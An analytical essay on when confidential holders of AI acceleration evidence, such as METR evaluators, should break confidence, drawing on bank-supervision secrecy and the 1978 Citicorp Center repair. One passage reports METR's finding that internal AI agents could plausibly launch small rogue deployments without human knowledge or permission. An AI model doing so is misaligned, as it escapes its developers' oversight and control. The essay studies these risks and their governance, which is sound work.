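# When a confidential holder of AI acceleration evidence should warn governments or the public

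## The evidence, its holders and what they have promised

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now use those models to help build the next ones. A small number of people inside and outside these companies can see unpublished data on how much this speeds up the work. Such data are acceleration evidence, and a person or body that has them under a promise of confidentiality is a holder. In ordinary times the promise does the public little harm and protects legitimate secrets, such as how a company trains its models and how much computing power it has. If the data one day suggest that AI progress is about to run faster than governments and the public can follow, a holder would have to choose between keeping the confidence and raising an alarm. Doctors, engineers, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have all faced some version of this choice, and they have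 not all settled it the same way.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Making a new AI model takes a lot of research labour. Engineers write the code that trains and tests it. Researchers think of changes to the algorithms or training data, run experiments to find out which ones help, and analyse the results. This is easier to hand to AI than most professional work because nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it has a clear measure of success. Automating AI research means using AI systems for this coding, experimenting and analysis. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that AI systems now produce most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that some research and development (R&D) staff delegate all their coding.

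AI research produces models that can do AI research themselves, which creates a feedback loop. A better model does more of the work, and does it faster, so the next model comes sooner and is better still. Suppose each generation of models doubles the pace of research. If each advance takes the same amount of research as the one before, a gap of twelve months between generations shrinks to six, then three, then six weeks. Such shrinking gaps would amount to an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. But if each advance takes twice as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas have already been found, the gap stays at twelve months.

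Chan and colleagues concentrate on a version of the explosion driven by software alone, because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips have to wait years for factories. They say it could be slowed by a shortage of easy ideas, the computing power needed for experiments, the data needed for training, tasks that may resist automation, and large training runs, which can take three months or more however good the researchers are. The evidence on whether these obstacles would hold is mixed and partly indirect. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Once models reach expert level at today's running costs, they say, a single frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now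 employ thousands.

All this could begin without any outward sign. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally and may never release some of them. The motive is commercial, because AI researchers are these companies' scarcest labour, and a company that can automate their work may gain more by keeping its best model to itself than by selling access to it. Most outsiders see progress only through public releases, which would then be a poor guide to the pace inside these companies. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting laws either cover this internal use inadequately or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

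### What the evidence consists of

No single measure is enough to tell whether AI is speeding up AI development, so holders use several kinds of records. The fullest recent example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, which spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and training compute (the computing power used to make a model), and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions internal tests of AI research ability and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. Chan and colleagues would add a company's accounts, since the returns to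 research are hard to estimate without knowing how the company divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

Companies publish some of this evidence. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is a steep rise, but the figure measures who does the work and only indirectly how fast the work goes. AI might have taken over the easiest quarter of the work first, or people might spend the time they saved on checking the results. To find out, someone would need to compare the figure with training results and compute records, which companies mostly keep private.

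### Four kinds of holder

What holders may do with the data depends on how they got it. Company staff see the most, but their employment contracts typically forbid them to disclose confidential information during or after the job. An employee who breaks that promise risks their career and a lawsuit. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers should adopt much stronger whistleblower protections, to assure the public that they follow their stated policies on unreleased models.

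Outside evaluators test a company's models or check its claims about risk. They usually work under a non-disclosure agreement, and the company decides how much they see unless a law provides otherwise. An evaluator that broke the agreement could be sued for damages, but it might be harmed more if no developer ever gave it access again.

Commissioned auditors check a company against an agreed standard, and the terms of the audit set its scope and who receives the findings. If those terms name only the client, an auditor who sees an emergency can report it only to the company that supplied the data. The line between auditors and evaluators is still blurred in practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators alongside METR, and cites a White House accord in which companies pledged to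 work with outside auditors or evaluators, apparently treating either as sufficient.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, differ from other holders because they would be warning from inside the state. Statutes limit what their officials may disclose, and disclosing classified material can be a crime. These laws restrict telling the public much more than telling a minister, although the terms on which a company shared its data might restrict both.

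There are real reasons for these promises. Anthropic explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. The arrangement also serves the public to some extent, because the evaluator would see nothing without the promise. A holder who breaks it to give one warning may therefore lose the access needed to give later ones.

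### From early tests to the 2026 pilot

METR's history shows how far such promises can change within a few years. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) aims to discover and publish evidence about what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. It believes the world needs early warnings backed by evidence, because events could move too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious. Most of its income comes from donations. It accepts no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for large amounts of free access to their models, which they can refuse.

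In its early work, under the name ARC Evals, METR tried out tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a decision about release. Some observers took the tests for audits, a description METR rejected in a 2024 note, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had the final version.

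By October 2025 the terms had loosened. METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and obtained further non-public evidence. It commented on the redactions in its published review, so an outsider could now give readers some idea of whether the missing passages mattered.

The pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, extended this to four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each also shared non-public information on what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and trends in the pace of progress. Those trends are acceleration evidence,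 although METR's main question was whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report covering all four. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main finding as that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

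No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the participants a draft for notice a week before publication and made minor edits after hearing their comments. This gave METR more independence than some earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit its reports for approval. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR explicitly mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Each company could also leave silently at any point before it had approved non-public information for the report.

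The silent exit is the more troubling of the two where warnings are concerned. A company whose data looked alarming would have had the strongest reason to leave silently, and its absence would have looked to outsiders much like a decision never to join. METR would presumably still have been bound by its promise of confidentiality after the company left.

METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected how it ran the pilot. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions but concedes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

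The report appeared on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period closed on 16 March. That is quick for 300 pages on four companies, but in an acceleration that packed years of progress into months, nine weeks could be a large part of the time available to respond.

*How We Protect Confidential Information*, a METR post from February 2026, describes the internal rules that keep METR's staff quiet between reports. The policy has six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by an animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interrogations. To prevent indirect leaks, staff should be careful about confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, and about forecasting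 on public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge. They may use only public information when they comment on a developer. These rules make sense as protection against carelessness, but they also rule out the indirect warnings that a worried researcher might try first, such as a hint to a journalist or an unusually pessimistic public forecast.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

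On 15 October 2026, in a case that directly concerned acceleration, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of an employee. Six evaluators moved into its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

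METR's eleven-week study of acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how much evidence a right to redact can keep from the public. AP (2026) reported the main finding the same day, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they concealed.

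On the same day METR published a review of the passages on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, having also read the private version. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The review appeared sixteen weeks after 15 July. Nothing terrible happened in the interval,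 and METR did not expect it to. But early warning thresholds exist to catch such cases, and the public learned of this one late and without most of the supporting evidence.

Even people who produce conclusions about AI risk disagree about how much those conclusions are worth without the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to have a settled way to verify or audit claims about it. On this view, nobody can build safety standards on judgements whose basis stays hidden. A holder who is allowed to publish a verdict but not the grounds for it therefore keeps only part of the power to warn, perhaps the less persuasive part.

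### If an evaluator saw an emergency

METR's summary of the pilot covers redaction, exit and notice of publication, but neither it nor METR's description of the confidentiality policy mentions an exception for emergencies. Both are short accounts of longer documents, so an unpublished clause may exist. The two accounts establish that METR may publish its conclusions at the end of an assessment. They don't mention a duty to warn, meaning a legal or moral obligation to alert people in danger even if that requires breaking a confidence. They also don't describe a faster route than a published report, or name an official whom METR should call.

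Britain's AI Security Institute partners with METR and funds it, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the United States Senate on AI agent incidents on 30 September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR would therefore know whom to contact, but it might be unsure how much it was free to tell them.

When should a holder break or bypass its promise, whom should it tell, and what harm could the warning do? One answer is to keep silent while the developer or a regulator arranges a fix, because publicity can itself cause the damage everyone wants to avoid. Others hold that a duty of confidence ends where it endangers third parties, so a holder who foresees serious harm must break it to protect them. A more cautious view is that holders should give governments the evidence first and warn the public later, once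 officials have had time to act. Advocates of early publicity reply that companies and officials tend to withhold bad news when only they know it, and that the people at risk are entitled to hear it while they can still act. Some would limit holders to existing legal channels, such as whistleblower statutes and mandatory reports, and repair those channels where they fail.

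## Keeping silent while a fix is arranged: how bank supervisors do it

Bank supervisors often know things about a bank that would frighten its depositors, but they almost never tell the depositors. An examiner who finds a serious weakness writes to the bank, demands a repair and keeps the finding secret. Supervisors do this because banks are unusual in that news of a weakness can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. A holder of AI acceleration evidence who followed this model would press the people who can act, and would not tell the public until the danger had passed.

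The closest proposal in AI is milder than that. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies publish high-level summaries of how they use their best models internally, and give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted third parties such as METR. Anthropic's statement that its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model is the sort of summary it means. The paper is readier to withhold figures on how a company divides its computing power between internal research and outside customers, although this is one of the better signs of acceleration. A rival that saw a company suddenly move computing power to internal research might feel forced to do the same. Where a summary would not remove that risk, the paper recommends giving the figures to regulators, or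 to outsiders under a non-disclosure agreement, instead of publishing them.

Charnock and colleagues have a second argument for confidentiality, which bank supervisors would recognise. A company that expects a reviewer to keep quiet has less reason to hide bad results from them. Charnock and colleagues admit that reports of this kind are hard to verify from outside, though they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead. For now, they would let each company decide what to make public and what to keep private.

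### What the law keeps secret

American bank regulators call their examination reports, ratings and letters to banks "confidential supervisory information". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Bank Supervision* (2026) that supervision depends on candid exchanges between examiners and banks, which in turn depend on secrecy. Under the current rule, with some exceptions, a bank needs the OCC's approval to show anyone else even its own examination report. The rule also suggests that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime.

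The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, proposed to loosen their rules on disclosing confidential supervisory information in the summer of 2026. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), a law firm's memo, describes the changes as potentially the biggest in decades. Banks could share supervisory findings with affiliates, service providers, candidates for senior jobs and possible merger partners without asking first. Conditions would apply, such as a limit of two possible merger partners per deal for national banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, only the OCC would remove the references to criminal prosecution.

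All these new recipients have business with the bank. Depositors would still learn nothing for 25 years, after which both agencies would allow the release of old material. The FDIC also proposes letting its chairman or key staff release information outside the listed categories for "good cause". According to Simpson Thacher, they would have to weigh, among other things, whether the disclosure served a legitimate supervisory purpose and whether it endangered financial stability. But the decision would stay with the agency's leadership, so an examiner who disagreed would be no freer to speak.

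AI companies could borrow another idea from the OCC's proposal, which would let banks give their supervisory findings to a trade association or non-profit that pools them and removes the names, provided the collection lasts no more than three months. The public would learn something about the overall pace from a pooled figure for acceleration across several developers, without one company learning what another was doing. With only a handful of developers, though, the names might be easy to guess.

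In another respect, American regulators have tightened secrecy. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that they will limit how they send and store the most sensitive material, partly by reading it at the bank instead. The FDIC and its fellow agencies have also promised to protect banks by telling them within 72 hours of discovering a material breach of their confidential data.

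British law is similar. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids regulators to disclose confidential information about a firm without consent, and the same applies to anyone who gets the information from them. Other sections allow disclosure for official purposes and make a breach a criminal offence. Parliament relaxed Britain's special rules for secret emergency loans after the financial crisis, for reasons explained in the cases below.

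### Why a warning can bring down a bank

A bank borrows money that its depositors can take back at any time and lends it to people who will repay over years. Suppose 100 people each deposit £1, and the bank puts all £100 into loans that will bring in £120 after two years. If it sells the loans early, it gets only 80p for each pound lent. In an ordinary year, 20 depositors want their money back. The bank sells £25 of loans for £20 to pay them, and the remaining £75 of loans brings in £90, or about £1.12 for each of the other 80 depositors.

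Now suppose that everyone asks for their money in the first year. The bank sells all its loans for £80, so the first 80 people in the queue get their pound back and the last 20 get nothing. A depositor should therefore wait if she expects the others to wait, but try to get there first if she expects them to run. Either expectation comes true if all the depositors share it, even though the loans are the same in both cases.

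*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gave this idea its standard form. In its model, ordinary deposit contracts have more than one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody has reason to depart from alone), and one of them is a run. The run itself causes real economic damage, so a false warning about a sound bank can be as destructive as a true one about a bad bank. The paper also shows that government deposit insurance can help in some circumstances. If depositors believe the guarantee, they have no reason to rush to withdraw, and the government may never have to pay.

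Dang, Gorton and colleagues (2017) defend secrecy more radically in *Banks as Secret Keepers*. They argue that part of a bank's purpose is to hide information about its loans, because people use deposits as money, and money works best when nobody has to ask what it is worth today.

Suppose an early saver has £10 and will need £7 next year. A project costs £6 now and in two years will pay £9 with a probability of three quarters, and nothing otherwise. If the saver buys shares in the project, he keeps £4 in cash. Next year an expert works out whether the project will succeed, and the share price moves to £9 or to zero. If it falls to zero, the saver is £3 short. A bank could avoid this shortfall by keeping information about the project secret. It takes the early saver's £10 and invests £6. Next year a second saver, who doesn't know how the project is going, deposits another £10. The bank now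 has £14 in cash, pays the first saver his £7 and has £7 left. It can promise the second saver £11 if the project succeeds and £7 if it fails, which averages out at the £10 she deposited. If she had known that the project was failing, she would have kept her money, and the first saver would again have been £3 short.

Dang and colleagues take this as a rationale for secret bank examinations, though they do not model runs. Their argument is about insurance, since the two savers can share a risk only while neither knows how it has turned out. The second saver in the example knows the odds of the gamble she accepts, but a real depositor whose bank is secretly in trouble may think there is no gamble at all, so the theory is a weaker justification for keeping her uninformed. Secrecy also does not last. Dang and colleagues cite studies in which unfavourable examination results eventually showed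 up in the prices of banks' shares and bonds.

### Northern Rock, 2007

Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with assets of more than £100 billion, and relied heavily on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions. When that market seized up in August 2007, the bank asked the Bank of England for help. At 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had received emergency support. The official announcement followed at 7 am the next day. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) recounts that long queues began to form outside some branches that day. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

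Depositors withdrew about £4.6 billion, a fifth of Northern Rock's retail deposits, over three days, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). On 17 September the Treasury announced that it would guarantee the deposits, and the queues disappeared, but depositors withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

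Northern Rock is the best example for anyone who wants holders to keep silent, because news of the bank's rescue set off the run on it. The Independent reported that Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, said afterwards he would have preferred to lend covertly and publish the details later. He blamed a European directive on market abuse for preventing this. According to *Searching for culprits in Rock debacle* (Warner, 2007), officials in Brussels replied that the directive had exemptions for banks in distress.

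The Treasury Committee instead blamed the directors' reckless reliance on wholesale borrowing and the regulator's failure to stop it. It thought the authorities should have completed and announced the rescue within hours of deciding on it, not days, and should have had a guarantee ready. Under the insurance scheme of the time, small depositors could lose part of their savings, so it made sense for them to queue to withdraw their money. The eventual guarantee removed that reason, even though everyone by then knew how weak the bank was. Publicity did great damage at Northern Rock in the days between the bad news and the guarantee.

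### The secret loans of 2008

A year later the Bank of England was able to lend covertly. HBOS began to draw emergency loans on 1 October 2008 and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) on 7 October. Their combined borrowing peaked at £61.5 billion on 17 October, according to *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012), which the Bank commissioned. The National Audit Office (2009) found that the two banks had handed over more than £100 billion of collateral, and that a Treasury indemnity covered up to £18 billion of the lending. Both banks had repaid everything by 16 January 2009. The public learned of the loans on 24 November 2009, almost fourteen months after the first one.

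The lending stayed secret partly because the Bank gave the two banks Treasury bills in exchange for mortgages and other loans, and these bills looked exactly like the ones many banks were already getting from an open scheme. Few outsiders could also have picked out two struggling banks in the general panic of that autumn.

Plenderleith judges that without the loans HBOS would very probably have had to close within days, and that RBS would have followed when its dollar funding dried up. He thinks the secrecy was right, and nobody he interviewed disagreed, although many of them had taken part in the events. Markets hardly reacted when the news came out. Northern Rock had received the same kind of loan from the same central bank openly, but comparing it with the secret loans is an imperfect test of secrecy. On 8 October 2008, one week into the secret lending, the government announced that it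 would put new capital into the banks and guarantee their borrowing. Plenderleith says that nobody can separate the effect of the loans from the effect of those measures. After the announcement, the secrecy protected two banks that the state was visibly backing.

Several people who might have expected to know about the loans did not. By convention, the chancellor tells the chairs of two parliamentary committees when the government takes on a confidential liability like this, but this time he chose not to. Some members of the committee that sets British interest rates did not know either. Lloyds TSB was in the middle of taking over HBOS, and its investors could not have learned from any public source that HBOS was relying on emergency loans, which reached £25.4 billion on 13 November. Keeping the loans secret prevented a panic, but it also meant that people made large decisions based on a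 false picture of the banks' finances.

Britain responded by making secrecy easier and oversight of it stricter. The Banking Act 2009 ended the duties to publish a weekly balance sheet and to register the Bank's claims on a borrower's assets, either of which could expose a secret loan. The chancellor must now brief the two committee chairs orally when an indemnified loan is made, and must discuss with the governor every three months whether it is time to tell Parliament. Plenderleith gives two conditions for disclosure: the bank should have found a lasting way to survive without the loans, and the financial system should be steady enough to absorb the news.

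### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

The case for silence depends on supervisors using the time well, and at Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to American technology start-ups, they did not. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, admitted in a 2023 report on the bank's failure that examiners had noticed in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that it was handling interest-rate risk poorly. They issued a formal finding only in November 2022. They then planned to downgrade the bank's confidential rating, but the bank failed before they had finished.

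The run came after the bank itself told investors, on 8 March 2023, that it had sold securities and meant to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve released the previously unpublished supervisory findings with its report, as the law firm Shearman & Sterling noted, when they could no longer hurt the bank or help its depositors.

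The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had been too deliberative and had kept gathering evidence in a consensus-driven culture. Secrecy did not cause that culture, but it removed one of the few pressures that might have made the supervisors act faster, because no journalist, investor or rival expert could ask why three years of examinations had produced no formal finding. An earlier public warning might well have started the run sooner, but it might also have come while the bank was small enough, or interest rates low enough, for a repair to be cheap.

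Failures alone are a poor basis for judging supervisory silence. When an examiner quietly gets a bank to fix its problems, nobody outside hears of it, so most successes are missing from the public record. The same secrecy makes them hard to count.

### When publishing bad news calms people

In the spring of 2009 American supervisors tested whether the country's 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession. On 7 May, contrary to supervisory tradition, they published the results for each company by name. Ten of the companies needed more capital, about $75 billion in all. Confidence improved, and by November nine of the ten had the capital they needed.

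*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) offers a theory of why this can work. When investors cannot tell good banks from bad ones, they may refuse to fund either, so silence can hurt sound banks too. Publishing the banks' condition lets the sound ones borrow again but exposes the weak ones to runs. A government with enough money to protect the weak banks can therefore reveal more than one without it. The US Treasury had promised beforehand to supply any capital that the tested companies could not raise privately. Investors therefore learned the size of the shortfall and who would cover it at the same time, whereas Northern Rock's depositors had not.

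### How far the comparison reaches

Supervisors can keep quiet about a troubled bank because they have other ways to make it change. They can lend to it, restrict its business or close it. The Bank of England lent to Northern Rock on condition that it conserve cash and get approval before paying a dividend. A troubled bank accepts such terms because it needs the money. An AI developer whose research is speeding up doesn't need money from an evaluator, and it may regard the acceleration as a success. The evaluator can influence it only through persuasion and the possibility that it will publish. If the evaluator promises never to go public, it removes most of the developer's reason to follow its private advice.

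Charnock and colleagues partly meet this objection by including regulators among the recipients. A regulator that could halt or limit a company's internal use of its models would be much like a bank supervisor. If the same data went to a body that could only file them, the arrangement would have the secrecy of bank supervision without the power to intervene that justifies it.

The other, more basic difference is that a rumour can cause a bank run, but telling people that AI research has doubled in speed does not double its speed. The main argument for secrecy in banking, that the warning causes the failure, therefore mostly doesn't apply to AI. Disclosure could still do harm in two ways. Rivals might race if they learned that a competitor was pulling ahead, though that possibility needs evidence of its own. Some details could also let other companies copy the methods behind the acceleration,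 which was Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's study. That is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a much weaker one for withholding the conclusion that progress has become dangerously fast.

Delay would also have a different effect in an intelligence explosion. The secret loans of 2008 supported the banks while the government prepared a rescue, so each week of secrecy brought them closer to safety. In an intelligence explosion, governments would fall further behind with every week of silence, unless somebody was using the time to slow AI development or to prepare. Plenderleith's conditions for disclosure would be a poor guide here, because a holder who waited for the situation to become stable might wait until it was too late to respond.

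Silence can still be appropriate when a holder has told someone with the power to act, that person is carrying out a specific fix, and early publicity would interfere with it. Even then, someone has to decide when the silence ends. Britain now reviews its secret loans every three months, and Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use of AI changes significantly. If AI made a year's progress every month, three years' progress would occur in 90 days. The requirement to report significant changes sooner would then matter far more than the 90-day schedule, and under their proposal it would depend on the developer noticing and reporting the change.

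## The Citicorp Center: a flaw repaired without telling the public

In 1978, engineers secretly repaired the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in New York that they thought a strong wind could bring down. They kept quiet because they feared a panic and had a repair that would take about two months. They couldn't argue, as bank supervisors do, that a warning would cause the disaster, because publicity would not have made the tower more likely to fall. Engineering teachers later held up the case as a model of professional honesty, although the tower's tenants and neighbours did not learn for 17 years how dangerous the engineers had thought it was.

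### Stilts, bolts and diagonal winds

The banking group Citicorp opened its new headquarters in midtown Manhattan in 1977. A church owned one corner of the site and sold it on condition that the bank build a new church there, with none of the tower's columns passing through it. William LeMessurier, the structural engineer, therefore stood the tower on four 114-foot columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. V-shaped steel braces inside the walls carried the load to the columns. Near the top, a 400-ton block of concrete called a tuned mass damper slid on a film of oil to reduce the tower's sway, and it needed electricity to work.

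LeMessurier had specified welded joints for the braces. The steel contractor offered to save Citicorp $250,000 by using bolts instead, and LeMessurier's New York office agreed. According to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the case public, he heard of the change only in May 1978. It didn't worry him at first. The next month a student called him with questions about the columns, and he decided to calculate for a lecture how the braces would handle diagonal winds, which hit two sides of a building at once. The city's building code required calculations only for winds that hit one side head-on. He found that a diagonal wind increased the strain on half of the braces by 40%.

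The increase for the bolts was 160%. Wind pulls at a joint, the building's weight presses it together, and the bolts carry only the difference. Suppose a head-on wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, so the bolts carry 25. If a diagonal wind pulls with 140, the weight still presses with 75, and the bolts carry 65.

LeMessurier's staff had also left out a safety margin. Vardaro (2016), in *LeMessurier Stands Tall*, explains that industry rules let engineers subtract only three quarters of the force exerted by the building's weight. The staff had subtracted all of it, and so used about half as many bolts as they should have.

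On 26 July LeMessurier took his figures to Alan Davenport, the Canadian expert who had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel. Davenport told him that the real stresses could be higher. LeMessurier then spent a weekend going through the tower joint by joint. The weakest joint was on the 30th floor, and its failure would bring down the whole building. From weather records he estimated that a storm strong enough to break that joint would come about once in 16 years if the damper lost power, and once in 55 years if it kept running.

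He later wrote that collapse had been 100% certain by the end of the century, as Holland reports in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*. His own estimate of a one-in-16 chance each year implies a lower figure, about 76% over 22 years, even assuming the damper would fail in every major storm. That was still an intolerable risk for an occupied tower.

### Whom LeMessurier told

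On Monday 31 July LeMessurier tried to reach the tower's architect, Hugh Stubbins, who was away, so he told Stubbins's lawyer instead. The lawyer advised him to speak to his liability insurer before speaking to Citicorp, and the insurer warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone else. On Tuesday he explained the danger to the insurer's lawyers, who called in Leslie Robertson, an engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center. Stubbins learned of the danger that evening. On Wednesday he and LeMessurier told Citicorp's executive vice-president, John Reed, and within hours the chairman, Walter Wriston, had offered his support. The Red Cross learned of the danger the following Monday. LeMessurier told city officials on Tuesday 8 August, eight days after his first call.

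That morning, before the meeting with the city, Citicorp had issued a press release that mentioned some extra welding and said the engineers had assured the bank there was no danger. LeMessurier had helped with the cover story. One of Davenport's assistants had told him that winds might be slightly stronger than the original tests predicted, and he passed this on to Citicorp as a possible explanation for the work. The acting building commissioner, who by then knew the truth, gave reporters the same explanation.

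On 9 August a New York Times reporter tried to reach LeMessurier. LeMessurier called back shortly after six in the evening and got a recording, because a strike had just shut down the Times and the city's other major papers. Most of them did not publish again until weeks after the repair was finished.

Carpenters opened the walls each evening, welders worked from 8 pm to 4 am, and labourers cleaned up before the office staff arrived. The welders fixed two-inch steel plates over more than 200 joints, starting with the most critical, and LeMessurier kept recalculating the order. Citicorp installed emergency generators for the damper, and forecasters sent wind predictions four times a day. If a dangerous storm approached, the police and the mayor's emergency office would evacuate the tower and the blocks around it, and up to 2,000 Red Cross workers would provide food and shelter. The Red Cross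 estimated that a collapse could kill as many as 200,000 people, according to Vardaro.

Early on 1 September, Hurricane Ella was off North Carolina and heading for New York. LeMessurier told the bank that the welders had already fixed the most critical joints, and that with the damper running the tower could survive any storm weaker than the kind expected once in 200 years. Ella turned out to sea a few hours later. The welders finished in October. LeMessurier and his partners paid Citicorp $2 million, the sum their insurer had agreed to cover, towards a repair that cost at least $4 million.

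### The defence of quiet repair

LeMessurier thought he had to have a solution before he told anyone about the problem. "You don't just cause havoc without having a solution," he said in a speech 20 years later. He believed that the tower was safe in all but the most violent weather, so telling tenants on a calm day in August would have done little except frighten them. Forecasters can usually warn of a hurricane at least a day ahead, and the city planned to use that time to evacuate people.

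Keeping such a flaw from the public may also make other engineers more willing to report their mistakes. Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the repair for the contractor, told Morgenstern that nobody would ever speak up if the city punished a man like LeMessurier for doing so. He was defending the officials' leniency, but an engineer who expects a public scandal also has more reason to hide a flaw. The profession largely agreed that LeMessurier had behaved well. Hoke (2007), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, called his conduct exemplary, though her column does not mention the secrecy.

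### What the silence cost

In 2002 the architecture professor Eugene Kremer attacked this reputation in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, arguing that tens of thousands of people who lived and worked nearby had a right to decide whether to stay, and that the engineers, the bank and the city took that decision away. The evacuation plan covered 156 city blocks, but their occupants would have heard of it only if a hurricane was approaching. That would not have helped in a sudden storm, which is why Robertson worried more about tornadoes than hurricanes. Marani (2025), in *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis*, reports that even the church beneath the tower had no part in the disaster planning.

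Kremer also objected to the false statements. LeMessurier told the trade magazine Engineering News-Record in August 1978 that the tower already had more than enough support. He later called such statements white lies and "entirely moral". Once welders were at work on a new skyscraper, people were bound to ask why, and the bank and the city could keep the secret only by misleading them. A holder of acceleration evidence might be in the same position if a journalist asked whether anything unusual was happening.

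Fear of panic also cannot explain why the silence lasted until 1995. The tower was sound by October 1978, and other engineers could have learned from the mistake. LeMessurier discussed the tower at an engineering congress in April 1995 and still did not mention the crisis.

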